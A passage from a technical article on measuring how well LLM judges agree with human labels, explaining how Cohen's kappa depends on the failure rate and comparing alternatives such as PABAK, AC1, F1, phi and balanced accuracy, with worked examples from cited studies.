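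Agreement limits how many percentage points the estimated failure rate can be off by, but people usually judge small failure rates in relative terms, such as whether the rate has halved since the last version. To guarantee that the estimate is off by no more than a tenth of the true rate, a developer would need 96% agreement when the true rate is 40%, 99% when it is 10%, and 99.9% when it is 1%.

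Readers can use the same arithmetic to check a published claim. If a developer reports a failure rate of 1% and 95% agreement on the same outputs, at least four of the five percentage points of disagreement must be missed failures, because the judge flagged only 1% of the outputs. The true rate is then between 4% and 6%, at least four times the published figure.

Agreement can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the judge flags 3% of the outputs and agrees with the human labels on 95%, at most 8% of the outputs are failures. This is enough to show that the rate in the sample is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%.

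## Reading kappa: how it changes with the base rate

A judge that never flags anything can agree with people 99% of the time, but its kappa is 0. This is a good reason to prefer kappa to raw agreement. But kappa depends on both how well the judge performs and how common failures are, so the same judge can get very different kappas on different sets of outputs.

### Kappa as a function of the failure rate

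Judge and human both call an output a failure in a share π · Se of cases. If their verdicts were independent, they would do so in a share π · q. The difference is

π · Se − π · q = π(1 − π)J

The excess of joint passes over chance is the same size, so observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by twice this amount. The denominator of kappa, 1 − pe, is how often the two would disagree if their verdicts were independent, which is π(1 − q) + q(1 − π). Dividing gives

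κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

J belongs to the judge, but π appears throughout. For the example judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, the results are:

| True failure rate (π) | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | κ | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 | almost perfect |
| 10% | 94.5% | 79.2% | 0.74 | substantial |
| 1% | 94.95% | 93.3% | 0.25 | fair |
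| 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.03 | slight |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. When half of the outputs fail, the denominator is one half regardless of the flag rate, and κ equals J.

As the failure rate π approaches zero, agreement approaches the judge's specificity of 95%. Chance agreement also approaches 95%, because a human who passes nearly every output will match any judge about as often as that judge passes an output. Kappa therefore approaches zero. Once π is much smaller than the false-alarm rate, κ is roughly 2πJ / (1 − Sp), or 34π for this judge, so a tenfold drop in the failure rate cuts kappa about tenfold. Kappa stays above zero in this limit only if the judge has no false alarms. With Sp = 1 and Se = 0.90, κ would approach 0.95.

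Kappa also falls when nearly everything fails, to 0.14 at a failure rate of 99%. Between failure rates of 25% and 75%, the example judge's kappa stays between 0.78 and 0.85.

This makes it risky to compare kappa between studies. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 is worse than the example judge on both measures, yet its kappa is 0.50 on a set where half of the outputs fail. The example judge's kappa is 0.25 at a 1% failure rate, so someone who chose the judge with the higher kappa would choose the worse one.

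A judge also needs much higher specificity to earn the same label when failures are rare. With a sensitivity of 90%, a judge needs a specificity of only 71% to reach "substantial" agreement (a kappa of 0.61) when half of the outputs fail. It needs about 91% when 10% fail, 99.0% when 1% fail and 99.9% when 0.1% fail.

### The two paradoxes

Medical researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s. In psychiatry, Spitznagel and Helzer (1985) called it the "base rate problem" and proposed a different statistic. In epidemiology, Thompson and Walter (1988) showed that kappa depends on the true prevalence as well as on the raters' error rates. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) then described two paradoxes, which are now the usual way to explain the problem.

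One is that raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with sets of 100 cases similar to Feinstein and Cicchetti's. Here are two of them, with one rater as the human and the other as the judge:

| | About half failures | Mostly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say failure (TP) | 45 | 5 |
| Only the human says failure (FN) | 6 | 5 |
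| Only the judge says failure (FP) | 9 | 10 |
| Both say pass (TN) | 40 | 80 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| κ | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Most of the drop in κ from 0.70 to 0.32 occurs because the judge is worse at recognising failures in the second set, and the rest is due to the base rate. The judge catches 45 of 51 failures in the balanced set but only 5 of 10 in the second, and its J falls from 0.70 to 0.39. Since κ equals J when half of the cases are failures, a judge with the error rates in the right-hand column would have a κ of only 0.39 on a balanced set. Agreement is the same in both sets, so it does not show this change in the judge.

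The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when the two raters' overall rates are further apart. Both of these judges agree with the human on 60 of 100 cases:

| | Judge flags 70 | Judge flags 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say failure (TP) | 45 | 25 |
| Only the human says failure (FN) | 15 | 35 |
| Only the judge says failure (FP) | 25 | 5 |
| Both say pass (TN) | 15 | 35 |
| Human failure rate | 60% | 60% |
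| Agreement | 60% | 60% |
| κ | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Chance agreement is 54% on the left and 46% on the right, where the human fails most cases and the judge passes most. The same observed agreement therefore gives a higher kappa on the right, which Shankar and Bangdiwala consider the opposite of what one would want.

The judge with twice the kappa, which flags 30 cases, misestimates the failure rate by 30 points, and the other judge by 10. The higher kappa is still justified, because that judge is better at telling failures from passes, with a J of 0.29 compared with 0.13. In another pair of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, both with 90% agreement, the table with the higher kappa again has the less accurate flag rate. If the less common category is treated as failure, kappa is 0.44 where the flag rate exactly matches the true rate of 10%, and 0.74 where the flag rate is 30% and the true rate is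 20%.

### Constant agreement and a constant judge

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of prevalence with real data. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and judged whether each was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs (88%), with 52 "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then rebalanced the data by hand, keeping the seven disagreements but changing the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rose to 0.77.

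This shows that 88% agreement is compatible with very different kappas, but not that the same two examiners would have scored 0.77 on a balanced group of dogs. The examiners in the rebalanced data are far better at agreeing on a "no". They agree on 26 of the 33 eyes that at least one of them called "no", while the real examiners agreed on only one of eight left eyes.

To hold the examiners constant, we can treat one as the reference, compute the other's error rates and apply them to a balanced group. Kappa is then 0.40 or 0.12, depending on which examiner is the reference. Both figures are very rough, because one examiner said "no" to only two left eyes, but neither is close to 0.77.

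The right-eye ratings were nearly as unbalanced, with about nine in ten eyes judged fit for breeding, yet their kappa was 0.91. The examiners disagreed on just one right eye out of 58, and Kowalska and colleagues attribute the difference in kappa between left and right eyes mainly to the amount of disagreement. So a low kappa on unbalanced data can reflect real disagreement rather than an artefact of the imbalance. Before dismissing one as "the kappa paradox", it is worth checking how often the raters agreed on the rare class.

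### When almost every label is the same

With no examples of the rare class at all, kappa stops carrying information. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, had five AI judges sort 6,675 harmful requests into those asking for working code and those asking for knowledge. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters. These are the results for seven of the eight collections of requests; the eighth had only ten:

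| Collection | Share that most judges called code requests | Mean agreement between judges | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 100% | 98.9% | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 100% | 97.5% | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 99.9% | 92.5% | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 100% | 85.0% | −0.081 |
| Scam2Prompt | 71% | 90.1% | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 39% | 83.9% | 0.664 |
| AdvBench | 24% | 96.3% | 0.910 |

The judges agreed more on MalwareBench than on any other collection in the table, but their kappa there was about zero. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative for the four near-uniform collections and recommend mean agreement instead. Mean agreement measures how consistent the judges were on code requests. But a panel that answered "code" to everything would have 100% mean agreement, so this measure, like kappa, can't show whether the judges would recognise a knowledge request in the same collection.

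Formatting alone can determine the label distribution and so change kappa. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two answers, and the standard setup puts every preferred answer in position A. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that the correct label is then always "A", so kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. When they randomised the order of the answers, the 21 judges they tested had kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

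The skew can also be towards failure. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three AI judges checked answers that an automated attacker had tried to make wrong, and each judge failed 90% to 97% of those answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of answers, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. Khandelwal suggests reading a near-zero kappa in such data as a sign of skew. One judge passed 3% of answers and the other two passed 10% each. Every pair's disagreement rate equals the sum of its two pass rates, so no two judges passed the same answer. There were too few passes to say whether this was chance or a real inability to agree on what a good answer looks like.

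Kappas from such data are also imprecise. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Agreement was 84.2%. Kappa was 0.042, and its 95% confidence interval covered the whole scale from −1 to 1.

Pooling data sets can have the opposite effect and make kappa too high. Suppose a judge applies two criteria to equal numbers of outputs. On one criterion 90% of outputs fail, and the judge labels every output "fail". On the other 10% fail, and it labels every output "pass". Its kappa is 0 on each criterion because it never distinguishes between outputs within a criterion. But when the results are pooled, agreement is 90%, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.80. Young and Moody's overall kappa is 0.767, although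 45% of the requests behind it come from collections where kappa is about zero. Part of that figure reflects the judges' success in telling one collection from another.

### What the gap on MT-Bench does and doesn't show

Norman and colleagues also tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose A, B or a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts on 85.1% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.484. Across the 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than agreement.

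Chance agreement rises when labels are imbalanced, but the paper attributes the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 to balanced labels. It argues that balance raises chance agreement, which it puts at about one third for three equally common labels. With chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775. With two balanced labels, it gives 0.70. For kappa to fall to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%. With two labels, that would mean each rater chose the more common one about 82% of the time.

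A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out the pairs that experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third means that the judges matched the experts on only about 65% of all comparisons. This would happen if the judges rarely declared a tie when the experts did.

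The RewardBench results support this reading. RewardBench has no ties, and its labels are balanced when the order of answers is random, so kappa should be twice the agreement minus one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 95.6% agreement, this formula gives 0.91, and Norman and colleagues report 0.90. For GPT-4o, with 88.3% agreement, it gives 0.77, and they report 0.75. The MT-Bench result is a good reason to be suspicious of an 85% agreement figure, but readers can't use it to convert agreement to kappa for other judges, and it isn't an example of the base-rate effect.

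### Choosing kappa because the classes are unbalanced

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots respond to people with symptoms of psychosis. They wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people and three LLM judges applied these to the same 64 responses. Kappa against the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three.

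Reese and colleagues chose kappa over F1 because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner" and they expected the judges to answer "no" too often. Kappa is indeed zero for a judge that always gives the common answer. Unlike F1, it also does not depend on which class is treated as positive. For the judge in the running example, F1 is 0.26 with failure as the positive class and 0.97 with "pass", while kappa is 0.25 either way.

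But kappa isn't robust if "robust" means that it stays the same as the classes become less balanced. When failures are rare, kappa almost equals F1 for failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the example judge's F1 is 0.035 and its kappa is 0.033. Both fall as failures become rarer because false alarms far outnumber real failures.

The base rate's effect on kappa matters most when comparing criteria. Kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Agreement was highest on whether a response failed to suggest professional help and, for the majority vote, lowest on whether a response embellished a delusion. The researchers suggest that embellishment is harder to define, which is plausible, but kappa can also differ between criteria when a judge's error rates are constant. The example judge would have a kappa of 0.85 on a criterion that half of the responses violate and 0.61 on one that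 5% violate. To tell an ambiguous criterion from a rarely violated one, readers need the share of responses that people marked "yes" on each. They also need these shares to interpret the overall kappas, if those kappas pool all 448 judgements, because a judge can raise a pooled kappa by marking "yes" more often on the criteria that responses usually violate.

### The case for letting kappa fall

Some researchers do not consider kappa's dependence on the base rate a fault. Werner Vach titled a 2005 paper *The Dependence of Cohen's Kappa on the Prevalence Does Not Matter*, and Helena Kraemer had treated kappa as a coefficient of reliability in 1979. On this view, kappa should measure how well raters tell cases apart in a particular population, which is harder when nearly all the cases are alike.

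The argument is easiest to follow with two judges that have the same sensitivity and specificity and make errors independently of each other. The kappa between them is

κ = π(1 − π)J² / [q(1 − q)]

The denominator of this fraction is the total variance in a judge's verdicts, and the numerator is the part that comes from real differences between failures and passes. For two copies of the example judge, κ is 0.72 when half of the outputs fail, so 72% of the variance in their verdicts reflects real differences. When 1% of the outputs fail, κ is 0.13, and the other 87% of the variance is error. κ is working as it should here. It falls because there is little real variation to detect, while the judges' errors haven't shrunk along with it.

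This is a strong defence for anyone who wants to act on individual verdicts. As failures get rarer, the example judge's kappa falls along with its PPV, while its agreement rises. The drop in kappa correctly indicates that the judge's failure verdicts have become less reliable, which a reader looking only at agreement would miss.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company's report on its own product, includes an example of such a warning. An LLM judge looked at two versions of a web page and predicted which had won a real test with customers. On the 33 tests where the judge's repeated votes were unanimous, it was right 75.8% of the time. But version B had won 31 of the 33, so always answering "B" would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge chose A six times, was wrong every time, and missed both of A's wins. Its kappa was −0.10, which correctly showed no skill despite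 the 75.8% accuracy.

With only two wins for A, the exact value means little. If one of the judge's six A predictions had been right, with the number of predictions and wins unchanged, kappa would have been 0.18. Dooskin gives a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0 and calls the result inconclusive. The report also found that judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another at kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the real outcomes at about 0.2. So a high kappa among AI judges, like those in Young and Moody's study, can't replace a comparison with human labels or real outcomes.

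The defence works less well for a developer who wants to know whether a judge has improved or which of two judges is better. If the system fails less often this year than last, kappa can be lower on this year's outputs even though the judge is the same or better. Vach and Kraemer's position implies that this comparison is unsound, because if kappa describes a judge in a population, two kappas from different populations can't be used to rank the judges.

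### What kappa implies about a failure rate

Kappa places some limit on how wrong a flag rate can be. If a judge flags far more outputs than people do, many of its flags must be false, and this limits how high kappa can be. Kowalska and colleagues describe this ceiling, the highest kappa possible given how often each rater uses each category. For the left eyes it was 0.41, because one examiner answered "no" for two eyes and the other for seven.

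The ceiling has a simple form. Let R be the odds of a flag, q / (1 − q), divided by the odds of a failure, π / (1 − π), or the inverse of that ratio if the judge flags too little. Then κ can't exceed 2 / (1 + R), and so

R ≤ 2/κ − 1

When failures are rare, odds and rates are nearly equal, so R is about the factor by which the flag rate is wrong. At a kappa of 0.78, the median in Li and colleagues' healthcare review, the flag rate can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.56. If 1% of the validation set were failures, the judge would flag between about 0.64% and 1.56% of it. The factor can reach 2.3 at a kappa of 0.61, the bottom of the "substantial" band, and 7 at a kappa of 0.25. The example judge's flag rate is almost six times the true rate, and its kappa is close to 0.28, the highest possible at that flag rate.

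A low kappa doesn't mean the estimated rate is wrong. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two raters each put 5 of 100 cases in the rare category but never the same 5. If one rater is the human and the other is the judge, the judge has found none of the failures and kappa is −0.05. The judge's flag rate is still exactly right, because the human also flagged 5% of the cases.

The limit also applies only to the set on which the developer measured kappa, where the human labels already give the failure rate. Suppose the developer validates the example judge on a set that is half failures, so that there are enough failures to study. Kappa is 0.85, "almost perfect", and the flag rate of 47.5% is close to the true 50%. The developer then runs the same judge on ordinary outputs, of which 1% fail, and publishes the flag rate of 5.85% as the failure rate, next to the kappa of 0.85. Both figures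 are calculated correctly, but the published rate is almost six times the true failure rate, and the judge's kappa on those outputs would be 0.25.

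## Whether another single score solves the problem

Kappa falls as failures get rarer, so researchers have looked for a score that doesn't. Some changed kappa's correction for chance, while others borrowed scores from machine learning and medical testing. The table shows the main candidates for the example judge and, in the last row, for a judge that never flags anything.

| True failure rate (π) | PABAK | AC1 | F1 | φ | κ | Balanced accuracy |
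|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.925 |
| 1%, judge never flags | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 |

PABAK and AC1 rise from the 50% row to the 0.1% row, while the share of flags that are real failures drops from 94.7% to 1.8%. F1 and φ (phi) fall along with kappa, and balanced accuracy stays the same.

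### PABAK and AC1

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, in 1993. To calculate it, replace TP and TN with their average, do the same with FP and FN, and compute kappa on the new table. Both raters now call half of the outputs failures, so chance agreement is one half and

PABAK = (agreement − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2 × agreement − 1

PABAK is therefore just agreement on another scale. The example judge's 94.95% agreement becomes a PABAK of 0.90, although 85% of its flags are false. PABAK also averages FP and FN, which removes the difference between them, and that difference is the error in the flag rate.

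Shankar and Bangdiwala explain that Byrt and his co-authors recommended reporting a bias index and a prevalence index alongside kappa, rather than a single number. With each cell written as a share of all outputs, the bias index is FP − FN and the prevalence index is TP − TN. In the running example, the bias index is the 4.85-point error in the flag rate. PABAK and the two indices together determine all four cells of the table, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several indices.

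Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. It has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement:

AC1 = (agreement − pe) / (1 − pe), where pe = 2m(1 − m)

Here m is the average of the human failure rate and the judge's flag rate. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are rare when nearly all labels are the same. So when almost everything passes, AC1's chance term approaches zero, whereas kappa's approaches one.

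This keeps AC1 high when failures are rare by removing most of the correction for chance. AC1's chance term is at most one half, so AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement. Any judge with 95% agreement has an AC1 between 0.90 and 0.95, whether its errors are false alarms or misses. At a 1% failure rate, a judge that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.99, which is higher than the example judge's.

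Shankar and Bangdiwala give a table in which two raters never agree on a rare case. Kappa is slightly negative for this table, but PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend instead of kappa, is 0.895. A developer who relied on any of these three high scores would approve a judge that had missed every failure.

Researchers who validate LLM judges have started to use both scores. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a simulated witness for lawyers to practise questioning, and had an LLM judge score its answers. They checked the judge against their own labels and counted a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement, which for yes-or-no labels means at least 85% agreement.

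In one test, an evasive witness was supposed to give a usable answer when pressed. The judge found that 281 of 300 did, a failure rate of 6.3%. On the 48 cases that people also labelled, agreement was 91.7%, PABAK was 0.833 and AC1 was 0.898. These figures imply that the judge and the human both marked three cases as failures and disagreed on four others, but they don't show who marked those four as failures. If only the human did, the judge caught just three of seven failures. If only the judge did, it caught every failure, but four of its seven flags were wrong. The failure rate in the sample according to the human labels could therefore be from 6% to 15%.

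In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compared LLM and human judgements of whether a document is relevant to a search query. Relevant documents made up 27% of the judgements in one collection and 15% in the other. Mohtadi and Demartini grouped the query-document pairs by meaning and used AC1 as their main measure, because kappa fell towards zero in groups where nearly every pair had the same label.

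They wanted to find groups in which LLMs make systematic mistakes, and AC1 can hide some of these. Suppose 3 of the 100 pairs in a group are relevant and the LLM marks none of them as relevant. AC1 is then 0.97 and kappa is 0. Three relevant pairs are too few for either number to mean much, but a reader who saw only the AC1 would assume the LLM had no problem with that group.

### F1 and phi

F1 combines precision (PPV) and recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

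F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With failure as the positive class, F1 falls when false alarms outnumber real failures, so it helps reveal unreliable flags. But it leaves out true negatives. If 90% of the outputs in a set fail, a judge that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, although it doesn't distinguish failures from passes. Collot and colleagues call this a "fatal flaw" in a score for choosing judges.

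F1 also combines two numbers, precision and recall, that are more useful apart. The flag rate divided by the true failure rate is (TP + FP) / (TP + FN), which equals recall divided by precision. For the example judge, that is 0.90 / 0.154, or 5.85, so if a paper reports both precision and recall, readers can calculate how many times too high the flag rate was on the validation set. They can't calculate this from F1 alone, because a judge with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.154 would also have an F1 of 0.26, but its flag rate would be about a sixth of the true rate.

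Phi is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, with each failure coded as 1 and each pass as 0. It can be written as

φ = J × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

Rao and Callison-Burch show that on binary verdicts, phi equals the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τb. A paper that lists several of these repeats one number under different names, which can look like several pieces of evidence.

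Kappa has the same numerator as phi, up to a constant factor, but a different denominator. The two scores are equal when the judge's flag rate matches the human failure rate, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. For the example judge, phi is 0.36 and kappa is 0.25. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using this gap to measure how far apart the two rates are. The gap shows the size of the mismatch but not its direction. When kappa is 69% of phi, as in the example, the odds of a flag are either about six times the odds of a failure or about a sixth of them.

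None of the scores so far shows whether the judge overstates or understates the failure rate, because swapping the numbers of false alarms and misses leaves them all unchanged, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out for most of them. Swapping the two in the running example gives 10 false alarms and 495 misses, so 5.85% of the outputs are failures and the judge flags 1%. Agreement, PABAK, AC1, F1, phi and kappa are the same as before, but the judge now understates the failure rate by a factor of almost six instead of overstating it. Balanced accuracy does change, from 0.925 to 0.58.

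Phi also depends on the base rate, as results from *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) show. The paper tests LLMs on choosing which studies belong in a literature review, and ranks the models by MCC because most candidate studies don't qualify. "Include" is the positive class, so it plays the part of failure here. These are the results for two of its 24 reviews, with specificity and J worked out from the published figures:

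| | Review that included 1% of candidates | Review that included 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Specificity | about 0.86 | about 0.7 |
| J | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| MCC (φ) | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The LLMs distinguished relevant from irrelevant studies better in the review where their MCC was lower. So MCC, like kappa, can be used to rank models tested on the same data, but not to compare results from datasets with different base rates.

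### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues want a score that doesn't change with the share of failures in the labelled set, doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and gives both classes equal weight. Sensitivity and specificity together meet these criteria, but they may not rank two judges, because one may have higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend Youden's J, reported as balanced accuracy because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1.

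Their main argument is about comparing two models. If the judge's error rates are the same on both, the gap between the models' flag rates is J times the true gap. A true gap of 10 points shows up as 8.5 points when J is 0.85 and as 2 points when J is 0.20. The judge's false alarms raise both flag rates and mostly cancel out in the comparison. Collot and colleagues conclude that a higher J gives a stronger and more reliable signal.

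They also reject kappa. They argue that it measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

They illustrate the choice with the two judges from Meta that assessed 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / TN / FN | 63 / 133 / 784 / 20 | 47 / 69 / 848 / 36 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
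| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| κ | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| φ | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| Flag rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Accuracy, F1 and kappa are higher for B, while J is higher for A. Collot and colleagues say that A is the better judge and that anyone using accuracy or F1 would have picked the wrong one.

B is clearly better for a developer who publishes the raw flag rate, because its flag rate is much closer to the true rate. The argument for A applies only to comparisons and to corrected rates. Even for those uses it is incomplete, because it is based on how much of the true gap remains in the flag rates and leaves out the random noise in the measured gap.

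A flag rate q measured on n outputs has a sampling variance of q(1 − q)/n, which increases with q until q reaches one half. At this violation rate, a true gap between two models produces a 25% larger gap in A's flag rates than in B's, but the standard deviation of A's flag rates is also about 24% larger. A developer would therefore need only about 2% fewer outputs with A to detect the same small difference between two models. Below a violation rate of about 7%, the developer would need fewer outputs with B.

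In Collot and colleagues' other example, 20% of responses are violations. The first judge catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the good responses. The second catches 20% of the violations and never flags a good response. J is 0.225 for the first judge and 0.20 for the second, so Collot and colleagues again choose the first. But the second judge's flag rate is much less noisy, and that judge could detect the same small difference with about 25% fewer outputs.

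### What the simulation tested

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. For each scenario, they worked out which judge ranked the models best. They then scored the judges on a separate labelled set and checked how often each score picked that judge. The "ranking accuracy lost" is the average drop in the share of model pairs ranked correctly.

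| Score used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Ranking accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

When they made violations rarer in the labelled set, down to between 0.5% and 5%, the loss from using accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from balanced accuracy rose only slightly. This is good evidence against choosing judges by accuracy or F1. (The paper gives two versions of the sample sizes behind these results: 200 outputs per model and 800 labels in the main text, and 2,000 of each in the appendix.)

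The simulation is less informative about rare failures. The models' true violation rates ranged evenly from 1% to 50%, so only about 2% of the models were below 2%. Making violations rarer in the labelled set didn't change the models' own rates. The judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates were also random numbers between 0 and 1, so half of the judges flagged good outputs more often than violations. A score could do well largely by avoiding these judges, whereas a developer usually has to choose between judges that all work reasonably well. Collot and colleagues also didn't test kappa or phi.

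### Two judges at a 1% failure rate

Suppose that 1% of outputs fail and a developer can use either of two judges:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| J | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.895 |
| Flag rate | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 9% | 45% |
| κ | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| φ | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| q(1 − q)/J² | 0.123 | 0.028 |

X has higher balanced accuracy than Y, but its flag rate is almost 11 times the true rate, while Y's is less than twice the true rate.

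Correcting the flag rates removes this bias but doesn't make X the better choice. The corrected rate is the flag rate q minus the false-alarm rate, divided by J. Sampling n test outputs therefore gives it a variance of q(1 − q)/(nJ²), which is about four times as large for X as for Y. With 10,000 outputs, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points for X and 0.17 for Y, when the rate being estimated is only 1%.

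The result is the same for comparing models, which is the use Collot and colleagues have in mind. If a second model fails 2% of the time, the gap between the two models is 0.89 points with X and 0.79 with Y. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 10,100 outputs from each model with X, but about 2,700 with Y. X needs more outputs despite its slightly larger gap because it wrongly flags one good output in ten.

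These calculations treat sensitivity and specificity as known, but developers estimate them from a validation set. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the specificity estimate. This also favours Y, because estimates of a specificity near 0.99 vary less from sample to sample than estimates of one near 0.90.

J is a better guide when failures are common. When more than about 29% of outputs fail, X's corrected rate has the lower variance, because missed failures matter more and false alarms less. Many of the models in the simulation had failure rates that high.

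Kappa ranks X and Y correctly, at 0.15 and 0.57, but only because it is calculated at the 1% failure rate. On a validation set that is half failures, kappa equals J and would be higher for X. Phi is more exact than kappa because, when the error rates are known, the variance of the corrected rate is π(1 − π)/φ² divided by the number of outputs. At a given failure rate, the judge with the higher phi therefore always has the less noisy corrected rate. Kappa usually gives the same ranking, but in the example with 20% violations it is slightly higher for the noisier judge (0.30 against 0.29), while phi is lower (0.35 against 0.41). Phi also limits how many human labels a judge can save.

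### Choosing a score for a decision

A developer choosing between judges should first consider how the verdicts will be used. The developer should then calculate every figure in the table below at the failure rate expected in real use, except sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on that rate.

| Decision | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Publish the raw flag rate | FP − FN, the error in the flag rate |
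| Publish a corrected rate, or compare models | φ |
| Have people read every flagged output | Sensitivity, and PPV if reading time is limited |
| Delete or train on flagged outputs without review | PPV |
| Compare judges tested on sets with different failure rates | Sensitivity and specificity |

The table omits AC1 and PABAK because neither adds anything useful to raw agreement for these decisions. It omits F1 because precision and recall are more informative separately. Balanced accuracy summarizes sensitivity and specificity reasonably well when failures are common or the developer doesn't know how common they are. When failures are rare, it gives too much weight to catching them and too little to avoiding false alarms. Collot and colleagues themselves advise developers to also look at the two-by-two table and the error rates for each class.

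A single score also can't correct a published failure rate, because the correction needs both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a report gives a balanced accuracy of 0.925 and a flag rate of 5.85%. That balanced accuracy is consistent with several corrected rates. The corrected rate is 1% if sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95, but 6.9% if sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 1. If specificity is 0.9415, the corrected rate is zero, since every flag could be a false alarm.

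A developer who has the two-by-two table can calculate any of these scores, and can work out what they would be at another failure rate if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a developer who validated judges X and Y on a set that was half failures could find out, before using either, that Y is the better choice for a system that fails 1% of the time.

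## Recovering sensitivity and specificity from a published report

A reader who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true failure rate from its flag rate. Developers often don't report sensitivity or specificity, but a reader can sometimes calculate both from the figures they do report. In other cases, the reported figures are consistent with judges that have very different sensitivity and specificity.

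### The correction

The flag rate is q = (1 − Sp) + π · J, where J = Se + Sp − 1. Subtracting the false-alarm rate 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by J gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the running example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%, which is the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The paper uses it to estimate the share of correct responses, but it has the same form when failure is the positive class. If the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, the corrected rate is right on average. If they are estimated from a validation set, some bias can remain, but it shrinks as the set grows.

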